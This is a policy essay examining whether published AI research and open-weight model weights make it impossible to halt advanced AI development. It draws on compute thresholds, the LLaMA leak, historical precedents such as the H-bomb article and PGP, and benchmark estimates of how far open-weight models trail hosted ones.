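# Published AI research and open-weight models: whether their permanent spread lets anyone rebuild advanced AI after a halt

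## The argument that AI can no longer be given up

Companies and universities publish much of the research behind modern artificial intelligence (AI), often with the program code, and some companies let anyone download the finished models. Copies are now on computers around the world, and they would remain there if governments agreed to stop developing more powerful AI. A common objection to any such agreement is that somebody would use these copies to rebuild what the others had abandoned, and the states that had been ahead would have given up their lead for nothing.

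### What developers publish

Current AI models are neural networks, which are webs of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. These strengths are numbers called weights. During training, a computer runs the network on a vast number of examples and adjusts the weights after each mistake, so the weights come to hold whatever the model has learned. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the two most important stages. Pre-training gives the model its general knowledge and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Post-training refines the model for particular uses, with less computing and much more human labour.

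A research paper describes a method and the experiments that tested it, so readers learn what worked and perhaps why, but they get no code to run. A code release gives them code, but it may include only inference code, which operates a finished model, and not the training code needed to make a new one. Meta, for example, released its Llama models with inference code only.

A weights release is a set of files that, together with standard software, is enough to run the model. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Developers usually withhold the training data and some or all of the code. Without those, users cannot reproduce the model from scratch, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) calls such models "open-weight" and not "open-source". A few developers publish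 everything, but usually a person can have a working copy of a strong model and still have little idea how to make the next one.

Some of what developers know is never released. Companies keep many of their algorithmic insights secret. These are the techniques and design know-how that make a system better or cheaper. Experienced people also have tacit knowledge, which means skills they could not fully write down.

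The alternative to an open-weight model is a hosted one, whose weights stay on the developer's servers while users send it requests over the internet. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a host can do after release: monitor use, limit it, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a user or discontinue the model. Governments can intervene too. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the US government did so on 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released a model to the public, and access later returned in stages. None of this is possible with a downloaded copy. Its holder can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on without the developer knowing. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) counts thousands of open-weight text models that people have altered specifically to disable the safeguards.

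Anyone who can put questions to a strong hosted model can still copy some of its capabilities by training another model on its answers, a method called distillation. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples taken from a leading one. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it spreads existing capabilities but does not directly advance the most capable models.

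### Training compute and algorithmic progress

Researchers measure the size of a training run by its training compute, the number of arithmetic operations it uses. The unit is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, and a run of 10^24 FLOP uses a million billion billion of them.

Training a leading AI model takes far more hardware than running one. By Barnett's figures, training requires 10,000 to 100,000 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work), while running the finished model requires a cluster of only a few. Someone who can run an existing model therefore may not be able to train a new one.

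The compute required for a given capability also falls over time as researchers find better methods and assemble better data, a trend called algorithmic progress. Its rate is uncertain. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models of similar capability and finds yearly reductions from twofold to four-hundredfold, with a median of about tenfold, though its authors consider their method quite unreliable. A model that requires 10^24 FLOP today would require 10^22 in a little over four years if the reduction is threefold a year, or in under fourteen months if it is sixtyfold.

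*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the progress between 2017 and 2023 to two changes: the move from an older network design to the transformer, on which most leading models now rest, and a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of data it learns from. The benefit of both grows with the scale of training. If that is right, developers got much of the measured gain because their computing budgets were growing at the same time, and someone with only a small cluster would presumably gain less.

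### A draft agreement to halt

In a halt agreement, states agree to stop or cap the development of more capable AI. None exists, but there are drafts, including a particularly concrete one from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would aim to prevent the creation of AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people know how to build it safely, which might take decades.

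The draft works mainly through limits on compute. It also says that any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip, must be in a facility that its government has declared and that inspectors can monitor. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individual would fall under the rule by accident.

The two sorts of limit fit together. At realistic but optimistic settings, 16 H100s perform roughly 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, and from that one can work out how long the largest unmonitored cluster would need to reach each limit on training:

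| Training compute | Rule in the MIRI draft | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring | Up to 7.3 days |
| Above 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, approval by US and Chinese inspectors, monitoring | More than 7.3 days |
| Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of models that predate the agreement | More than about 10 weeks |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban on all training, apart from special exemptions | More than 2 years |

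The top limit is deliberately low by current standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025. The draft would let people keep using them. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can feasibly prevent the use of open weights that are already out, and they aim only to prevent large modifications, which is the reason for the 10^23 rule. A cap on compute would not be enough by itself, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models that fit under it, as Finke (2026) observes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The MIRI draft therefore also restricts some research.

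### What rebuilding would take

If such an agreement came into force, someone who wanted to break it or had never joined might try to rebuild an AI capability that states had given up or capped. This is called reconstitution. It differs from running an old open-weight model, which requires no rebuilding, and from developing capabilities that nobody had reached before the halt, for which no published method exists.

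Rebuilding advanced AI after a halt requires knowledge, only some of which is in papers, code and weights. It also requires chips, the buildings and electricity to run them, and people who can do the work. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research.

The last input is undisturbed time. Even a rebuilder with money and staff has to build facilities and then train a model, and other states may notice and intervene before it finishes. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took around four months, and the fastest planned build of a gigawatt-sized one would take twelve. Scher and colleagues suggest that if states had dismantled all their chips and chip factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure. They call an attempt to reach superintelligence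 before anyone can stop it "breakout", and much of their draft aims to make breakout slow. An actor's reconstitution capacity is how much it has of all four inputs together.

### The argument in five premises

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a short version of this argument in 2026, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They were arguing for making society more resilient to dangerous AI capabilities rather than trying to keep those capabilities out of other people's hands, but their reasoning also applies to a halt. They argue that nuclear nonproliferation was at least somewhat enforceable because a bomb needs enriched uranium, a requirement that is hard to get around. AI, they say, has no such physical bottleneck, its core techniques are well known, and rival states can match the best systems within months. Spelled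 out in full and applied to a halt agreement, the argument has five steps.

1. Nobody can recall what developers have published. Open-weight models have "no undo button", in the phrase of Özcan and colleagues, and the same goes for a paper or a piece of code that people have copied.

2. Published work reaches everyone who might want to rebuild, and it is close to the frontier. The frontier is the most capable models in existence at a given date. Comparisons usually leave out models that companies have not released, because outsiders cannot test them. The time that a later model needs to match a level the frontier has already reached is its lag, and for the best open-weight models Bengio and colleagues put it at less than a year.

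3. Published work contains most of what a rebuilder needs to know. The papers explain the methods, the code puts many of them into practice, and the weights supply a finished example to study, modify and learn from by distillation.

4. The other inputs are within reach. Chips are commercial goods, skilled people can move or train others, and algorithmic progress keeps lowering the amount of computing that the task requires. Sometimes it does so abruptly. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the transformer alone cut the necessary operations by a factor of 7.2, or around two years of ordinary progress.

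5. So the capacity to rebuild is effectively universal, and leading states gain nothing by holding back.

The fifth step is a conclusion that combines two claims, that others are able to rebuild advanced AI and that restraint gains nothing. The first could be true without the second, because the first concerns only capacity, while the second concerns rivalry and depends on how soon others would rebuild. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, states the worry behind the second claim, which is that a government that restrains its own industry may lose technological leadership to a foreign program. Gan also distinguishes the lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, from catch-up time, which is how long the follower will take to reach the level at which the leader has stopped. The two need not be equal.

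### How much the argument claims

The claim that AI "can be rebuilt" could mean a strong or a weak version. In the strong version, any state, and any reasonably organised group with some money, can rebuild frontier AI. In the weak version, several states can rebuild something close to it. Kapoor and Narayanan write that adversaries, "especially nation-states", can catch up within months, which is consistent with either version.

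The strong and weak readings need different evidence and have different consequences. When a Chinese company matches an American model a few months later, with a large data centre and hundreds of engineers, that is evidence for the weak reading but says almost nothing about what a group with 16 chips could do. If the strong reading is true, a halt would require monitoring practically everyone. If only the weak one is true, it would require persuading or monitoring particular states, perhaps only a few. Scher and colleagues assume something like the weak reading. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, would probably last only a couple of years. They therefore design an agreement that extends to all countries.

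Papers, programs and model weights already in circulation when a halt begins cannot be recalled. Developers can still decline to publish new work, or governments can forbid its publication. Owners can also withhold existing work that they have not released, such as the weights of a hosted model or a technique that a company keeps secret, for as long as they can prevent its theft.

The first premise concerns only the stock. The second also depends on the flow, because a stock that nobody adds to falls further behind the frontier while the frontier moves, but the gap stays the same if the frontier stops too. The fourth depends on the flow because it claims that rebuilding keeps getting cheaper, which requires new methods, whether the rebuilder finds them or reads about them. Gan's model of two rival countries makes a related distinction. The follower advances partly through its own research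 and partly through what spreads to it from the leader, and the second source shrinks as the gap closes because there is less left to learn.

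## Why a published paper or model cannot be recalled

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, that nobody can recall what developers have published. But even if a government cannot destroy every copy of a model, it may be able to make the copies hard to find or run. How well it can do this depends on where the copies go after release.

### Where the copies go

Most open-weight models are published on the website of Hugging Face, an American company. Developers upload the files, and anyone can download them. The site now holds more than three million public models, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's autumn survey.

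Nobody has a reliable count of the copies. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counts 2.2 billion downloads in the site's logs from June 2020 to August 2025, with at most one per user per day. *The ATOM Report* (2026) covers only about 1,500 language models but counts over 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) gives more than 3 billion in six months for the Chinese company Alibaba alone. The totals presumably differ partly because downloads have grown and partly because the counting methods differ. Longpre and colleagues also warn that automatic software keeps fetching old models that nobody meaningfully uses, so a download often doesn't mean that someone new has a copy.

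Where the size is known, models with fewer than a billion parameters (roughly, weights) account for 83% of downloads and those with more than 100 billion for only 1%, according to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, which summarises Hugging Face's summer survey. The largest models, which would matter most to someone rebuilding frontier AI, therefore have far fewer copies than the total download count suggests. Still, 1% of several billion is tens of millions of requests, and a model survives if a handful of people keep the files.

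Some people who download a model upload it again elsewhere. In August 2024 Runway, a company that makes video software, deleted its Hugging Face copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. Volunteers posted a complete copy at another address. Longpre and colleagues rank a repository with the model's name second in downloads among models uploaded to Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, behind DeepSeek-R1.

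A lawyer can write to the operator of a mirror, but peer-to-peer networks such as BitTorrent have no such operator. The software splits a file into pieces, and everyone who downloads it also passes pieces on to others, so no central server holds the file and anyone with a short link can join in. The system depends on continued interest, because the link stops working if everyone who has the file stops sharing it.

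People also change the files, commonly through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. This can shrink a model to about a quarter of its size, with some loss of quality, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Longpre and colleagues describe groups that compress, adapt and repackage other people's models. In the year to August 2025, one of them, lmstudio-community, accounted for 16.4% of the downloads of newly created models, while DeepSeek's own account had 9.6%.

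Alibaba's Qwen models have the most such descendants. Constellation Research quotes Hugging Face's count of 151,448 in August 2026, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, and by the end of November the number had passed 170,000. Alibaba's own figure for August is over 300,000. Some derivatives are small additions that work only with the original, but many are complete models with new names and different contents, so a search for exact copies of the original would miss them.

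Finally, people keep copies offline, and a terabyte of weights on a hard drive in a drawer sends no signal to anyone. *Proliferation*, a briefing from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, concludes that tracing a model's spread might be practically impossible once people have shared, leaked or stolen it.

Papers are even harder to recall, because a reader can remember the idea without keeping the file. Later papers restate the method, textbooks explain it and programmers write their own versions of the code. An author can withdraw a paper from the preprint server arXiv, but earlier versions stay available there. Anyone trying to recall the transformer would have to remove it from thousands of other papers, and the people who have built one would still know how it works.

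### The LLaMA leak

Meta tried to recall a model in 2023. It announced LLaMA, the first of its Llama language models, on 24 February and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. On 3 March somebody posted a BitTorrent link to the weights on the message board 4chan. According to the Centre for Future Generations, users had put the weights on several websites within about a week of the launch, in breach of Meta's terms.

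Meta sent takedown requests to Hugging Face on 6 March, and Hugging Face removed the copies. Two weeks later Meta sent a copyright notice to the code-hosting site GitHub about a small program that fetched the weights from a mirror, and GitHub removed the program. The notices worked where there was a company to receive them, but the BitTorrent copies stayed in circulation. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov had published llama.cpp, free software that could run compressed versions of LLaMA on a laptop. It contained no weights, so a notice about Meta's files could not apply to it.

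The licence did affect institutions with a reputation to lose. Several university groups that had adapted LLaMA published only the differences between their weights and Meta's, so users had to have the original weights already. Stanford researchers had retrained a LLaMA model for under $600 on answers from an OpenAI model. They took down the result, Alpaca, because of safety concerns, but their instructions for recreating it stayed on GitHub.

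It is hard to say what more persistent enforcement would have achieved. In July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, that anyone could download and most businesses could use, so there was much less reason to look for the leaked model. The episode is therefore evidence only of what one company could achieve with a few weeks of takedown notices. A coalition of governments using criminal law might clear websites more effectively, but it would also struggle to remove copies from private hard drives.

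### Two hosted models withdrawn overnight

In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic disabled its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer in the world. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company disabled the models for everyone because it could not check each user's nationality in real time, as Khawam explains in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026).

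Customers lost access to the model and kept only the answers they had saved, so nobody had to search for copies. The withdrawal was also easy to undo. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* that Mythos 5 came back first for a group of US organisations with separate government approval. On 1 July, after the government had lifted the controls, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable 5 was available globally again.

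The shutdown was harder to sustain than to impose. Anthropic argued that the capability that seemed to worry the government was widely available from other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) takes the reversal as a sign that such a restriction is hard to sustain while people can get comparable capabilities elsewhere. That may be right, but Anthropic had also agreed to additional safeguards, which gave the government another reason to relent. In any case, the difficulty came from rival products. A halt that covered all the leading hosts would remove those alternatives, except for open-weight models.

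### Survival, discovery and use

People who call a release irreversible may mean that copies survive, stay easy to find, or stay usable. The first claim is true. Once a model has been downloaded thousands of times, no known method would find and delete every copy, and a government that tried could not verify that it had succeeded.

How easily people can find a model, however, depends on a few businesses. In the summer survey, 1.5% of the repositories on Hugging Face received 99.2% of the downloads, so most people seem to take what is popular and prominently displayed. Interest also fades quickly. Active engagement with an open model lasts about six weeks on average (Hugging Face, 2026). If the large sites removed a model, a specialist could probably still get it, but many casual users would not bother, and people might gradually stop sharing the BitTorrent copies.

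Running a published model also often depends on companies that a government can reach. The largest models need far more hardware than most people own, so many users run them on rented servers, and the companies that rent out these servers have addresses, bank accounts and licences. Khawam similarly argues that export controls can still work after publication if they are applied at the right chokepoints.

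The law constrains people much less when they run a model on private hardware. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Chinese military users had adopted Meta's open-weight models although the licence forbade it. Such users can also remove the models' built-in safeguards.

American law has so far placed few restrictions on published weights. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued export controls on the weights of certain advanced models, but *The Open Weight Paradox* points out that the rule excluded weights developers had released to the public. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. In the summer of 2026 Washington debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

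Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, described pressure that September to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and quoted the Treasury Secretary saying sanctions were "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. Governments can act against the hosts, but they would face organised opposition from some of the largest companies in the industry.

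### Would a ban only drive models underground?

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) discusses the usual objection to banning open-weight models that fail a safety review. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights spread around the world in minutes. Peng thinks a US ban would keep the weights from legitimate American companies and researchers while bad actors abroad downloaded them anyway.

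MacCarthy replies that having to go underground would itself deter people from using a banned model. They would have to find it somewhere other than Hugging Face and run it somewhere other than Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's servers. Ordinary companies would be about as unwilling to do that as to buy stolen credit card numbers. Governments outlaw many things that determined criminals can still get, and the laws reduce how many people have them.

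Both of them could be right, because they have different users in mind. A business that wants to automate its customer service will not go looking for banned weights, but a ban will hardly hinder a state laboratory that wants to rebuild a frontier model and may have had its own copy for years. The second kind of user matters more for a halt agreement. A ban on old weights could reduce the number of people who use and improve them, and perhaps the income of the companies that serve them, but by itself it would do little to keep the files from a government that wanted them.

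MacCarthy concedes that US law cannot easily reach facilities and companies abroad, and proposes cooperating with China to address this. That cooperation is needed more now than it was a few years ago, because Chinese developers now make most of the popular open models on Hugging Face, according to 凤凰网. If only the United States enforced a ban, many of the original publishers could keep offering their files. A joint ban would leave far fewer convenient places to get them. The coalition in the MIRI draft would include both countries, so its members would at least have the legal means to try to enforce one.

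### The hydrogen bomb article

Governments tried to stop the spread of technical knowledge long before model weights existed. In 1979 the United States went to court to stop *The Progressive*, a political monthly in Wisconsin, from printing how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer without a security clearance, had pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out.

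Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction in March, and the magazine obeyed it for about six months. Meanwhile, other people researched the same subject. On 16 September a newspaper in Madison printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, that contained much of the same information. The government abandoned the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

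The injunction could stop one text, but other people could still reach the same conclusions. Several groups can likewise discover an AI technique independently, especially when most of the steps toward it are already public. But nobody can work out the billions of numbers in a model's weights by reading and thinking, so an outsider has to get the file or train a new model. An unreleased model is therefore easier to protect than the bomb design was. Once the weights are released, however, anyone who downloads them gets the working product, whereas Morland's readers got only a description.

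Judge Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide. "One does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement," he wrote, since the work requires a large industrial base and many skilled people. But he worried that the article might help a medium-sized country develop one faster. This concern is closer to the weak reading of the argument about AI than to the strong one.

Since 1979 only India and North Korea have joined the states that say they have tested a hydrogen bomb, and many experts doubt that India's test fully worked. Treaties, cost and the threat of sanctions surely contributed, so the record does not show how much was due to scarce materials. It does show that a design can be public for decades while very few states build it. Whether the same could be true of AI depends on how hard its other inputs are to get.

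### Encryption as a munition

The other precedent is a piece of software, which is closer to model weights. In June 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program that encrypts email so only the intended recipient can read it. US law at the time classed strong encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. People uploaded PGP to the internet, and it soon reached other countries.

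Customs investigators opened a criminal inquiry in 1993 into Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the encryption program PGP, and prosecutors closed it in January 1996 without charges. By then MIT Press had printed PGP's source code as a book, because the government did not apply the export rules to printed books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a newer version's printed code and rebuilt the program from it. In 2000 the government relaxed most of its controls on commercial encryption.

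The controls had failed to contain the copies, but they considerably affected use, because companies with products to sell obeyed them. Netscape, which made the leading web browser, shipped a version abroad with encryption so weak that in 1995 a French researcher broke a message in about eight days with borrowed computing time. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many web servers into using the old export-grade encryption. For years, a foreigner who cared enough could get PGP, while most ordinary customers abroad had much weaker encryption. Peng's objection and MacCarthy's reply are both consistent with that outcome.

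Whether the First Amendment protects encryption source code as speech also remains an open question. In 1999 a panel of a federal appeals court held that it does, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case and never issued a final ruling. It is equally unclear whether model weights are speech, as Vagle (2026) notes in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*. Weights are harder to defend as expression because no person writes them or can read them, but the research papers that describe them have a much stronger claim.

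PGP is an imperfect guide to what a ban on weights would do. It fit on a floppy disk and ran entirely on a home computer, so its users never needed a data centre that a government could inspect. Large models should be easier to control in this respect. But encrypted email is of little use unless recipients have compatible software, so restrictions that kept most people from installing PGP also made it less valuable to those who did. A model, by contrast, works for its owner even if nobody else has a copy.

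## How capable the released models are and what a rebuilder can do with them

Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so anyone who wants to rebuild advanced AI after a halt can start from the best one available. How much that helps depends on how capable that model is. The second premise is that published work is close to the frontier, and researchers can test this directly for models. They run open-weight and hosted models on the same benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and check when a hosted model first reached the best open-weight score.

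Estimates published since October 2025 range from about two to ten months. Much of the variation comes from which tasks the researchers chose and whether the developers could have seen those tasks beforehand.

### General capability

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the best hosted models on this index by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3). The lag varied widely over that period. In the summer of 2024, Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best hosted model for a few weeks.

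In May 2026 Epoch AI repeated the exercise for the first five months of that year and found a lag of four months. For each day, it took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the leading hosted model was not significantly better. This method counts a statistical tie as catching up, and the lag is six months if the open-weight model must score strictly higher. The rise from three months to four probably means little, because four is well within the earlier estimate's interval and the two calculations averaged over time differently.

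*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) gives the newest figure for the lag of open-weight models, based on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Chinese company Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model matched a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag was 93 days, because it grows by a day for every day without a better open-weight release. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out.

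### Public and private tests

A developer can train a model on a public benchmark's questions, on purpose or by accident, or on practice tasks that closely resemble them. The model's score then rises faster than the ability it is supposed to measure. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers are not supposed to have, so Epoch AI warns that its index may understate how far these models lag.

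Across 17 benchmarks in the spring of 2026, open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind hosted models on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the eight private ones. The lag is the time from when a hosted model first passes a given score to when an open-weight model passes the same score, usually measured at steps of five percentage points.

The private figure may be somewhat too high. Testers often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep their questions secret, and those companies sometimes set the models up badly. Some of the private benchmarks also partly leaked, which mostly favoured the developers of hosted models. Still, these problems seem unlikely to explain a gap nearly twice as long.

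DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. Its technical paper says that V4 trails the frontier by three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, estimated a lag of about eight months using nine benchmarks, including two whose questions the testers had held back. The Chinese developer and the American agency both have a stake in the comparison, but the held-back questions are a reason to take the longer estimate seriously.

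Benchmarks of either kind are also tidier than ordinary work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their tests. They and their colleagues at SemiAnalysis, an AI industry analysis firm, still kept using Fable for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better software around it.

Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks taken from its own staff's work. Hosted models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, while open-weight models struggled even with those (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). With so few tasks and one attempt at each, this result is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the private benchmarks.

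### Hacking ability

Governments separately measure how well models can break into computer systems, because criminals could use that skill as soon as a model is released. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two open-weight models in mid-2026. On 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model that was five months older.

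The institute also uses longer tests, in which a model must get through a simulated company network in 32 steps. On these, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore gives a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten for models released between January and September 2025. It treats the network tests as weaker evidence because there are few of them. It also warns that open-weight models might not repeat the unusually large jump that two hosted models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April.

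At first they did not. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July, it reached step 17 of the same simulated attack on average, compared with step 28.5 for the strongest American models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a separate test with 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest models achieved it 20 times on average.

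But by October Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, had nearly reached the April level. It scored 160 on a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index, just below GPT-5.5 at 162. Barry bases the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on that comparison. The best hosted models had reached 171 by then. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores rest on only a few tests.

The lag also varies with the skill being tested. CAISI (2026) judged GLM-5.2 to be six months behind overall but four months behind in hacking, whereas Kimi K3 was strong on general benchmarks and weak at hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests a reason for Kimi's weakness. A White House adviser had accused Moonshot of training Kimi on answers from Anthropic's Fable, and Anthropic blocks answers to advanced hacking questions, so Kimi would have had few examples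 of advanced hacking to learn from. If that is what happened, hosts can lengthen the lag in the areas they guard most closely.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues think open-weight models are catching up with hosted models faster than before. They divide the history of language models into three eras, each with its own benchmarks, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first hosted model of each era. That took 8.5 months in the second era, which began with OpenAI's reasoning model o1, and 4.8 months in the third, the era of models that carry out long tasks on a computer. By their account, the time has roughly halved with each era.

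The result depends on which model counts as the first. For the third era they chose Claude Opus 4.5, although GPT-5.2 came out a few weeks later and did better on their tests. Open-weight models needed six months to match GPT-5.2. The first model of an era is also a fixed target, and the frontier keeps advancing while open-weight models catch up with that target. In their analysis, Llama 3.1-405B was the model that finally overtook GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, whereas Epoch AI rated it level with the best in 2024. Raschka puts it 71 days behind. These figures could all be correct, since they measure different things.

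Other evidence on the trend is mixed. AISI found that the lag in hacking had shrunk, but on the 17 benchmarks the lag was shortest in January 2025, when DeepSeek published R1, and then grew. It is unclear whether the lag is now growing or shrinking, but most recent estimates put it between three and ten months.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All these comparisons leave out models that companies have built but not released. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. If Anthropic finished its Mythos model in mid-February 2026, as they assume, 114 days passed before the public could use Fable, which is built on it. Adding these delays to a measured lag of four months would put open-weight models about eight to eleven months behind the best existing models.

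That is a rough estimate from two cases, one of them based on a guess. Developers of open-weight models presumably have unreleased work as well, so the companies may be closer in capability than their products are, but a rebuilder can only download what somebody has published.

A lag of several months can matter a lot. On Epoch's test of whether a model can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts open-weight models about seven months behind on this test. The second premise is therefore right if "close to the frontier" means within about a year, but not if it means the public already has what the leading companies have.

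### What a rebuilder gets

Someone who downloads a model can have a working system the same day, and the smaller models need little hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year earlier or less.

Open-weight models can also be cheap to use. At advertised prices, one run of AISI's network test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. After a halt, these prices might disappear along with the companies offering them, but running the models would take no more computing than before.

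In a controlled test at Epoch AI, one such system, GLM-5.3, analyzed security fixes for the Firefox browser that had not yet reached users and developed working attacks on the flaws they repaired. The attacks worked on six versions of Firefox and cost about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

A rebuilder would also want to use the model for AI research. It can write and debug training software, sort data, run routine experiments and generate training examples for another model. Cloutier and colleagues consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's products a commercial success. So a small team with such a model could probably do the work of a somewhat larger one.

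A rebuilder with an open-weight model would still need people who knew what to try next. In Epoch AI's trial, even the best hosted models fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting the results, which make up much of AI research. Models may improve at this, and if they do so before a halt, the next generation of open-weight models would be far more useful to a rebuilder than the present one.

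Third, a rebuilder can use the released weights as a base for further training. Pre-training is the most expensive stage, and anyone who downloads the weights gets its result for free. DeepSeek, for example, published V3 in December 2024 and trained it further to make R1 and then V3.2, which came out a year after V3. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and V3.2 took 4.2 × 10^24 in total, so the further training used roughly a quarter as much compute as the original run. It raised the score on Epoch's index from 133 to 146. This 13-point gain is larger than the eight-point gap between open-weight models and the hosted frontier in early 2026.

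Anyone could have started from the same weights, but DeepSeek also had the data, the software and the engineers who had built V3.

### What the weights leave out

A weights release usually comes with a short description of how many layers the network has, how wide they are and how the software should connect them. An engineer can learn the network's structure from this description, but can learn much less from the weights about how the developer produced them.

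The training data is the largest omission. A language model learns from trillions of words that its developer has collected, cleaned, sorted and mixed in particular proportions. Researchers can sometimes get a model to repeat passages it has memorised, but they cannot reconstruct the collection from the weights. Later stages of training use exercises with automatic checks, such as programming problems with tests that show whether a solution works. Building thousands of good exercises takes a lot of effort, and developers seldom publish the full set.

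The training code is often missing too. Training a large model requires dividing the work among thousands of chips, keeping them busy and recovering when some fail. The weights don't show how a company did this.

The released models also don't include the developer's reasons for deciding how fast the network should adjust its weights, when to change the mix of data, or which designs to abandon after a disappointing trial. A rebuilder who has only the outcome of these decisions may have to repeat the failed trials. Some of the reasons are in published papers, and others remain company secrets.

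Some releases leave out even the pre-trained model. In August 2025, OpenAI published only the post-trained versions of its gpt-oss models. People can still adapt them, but they have to work with or undo the behaviors OpenAI trained into them.

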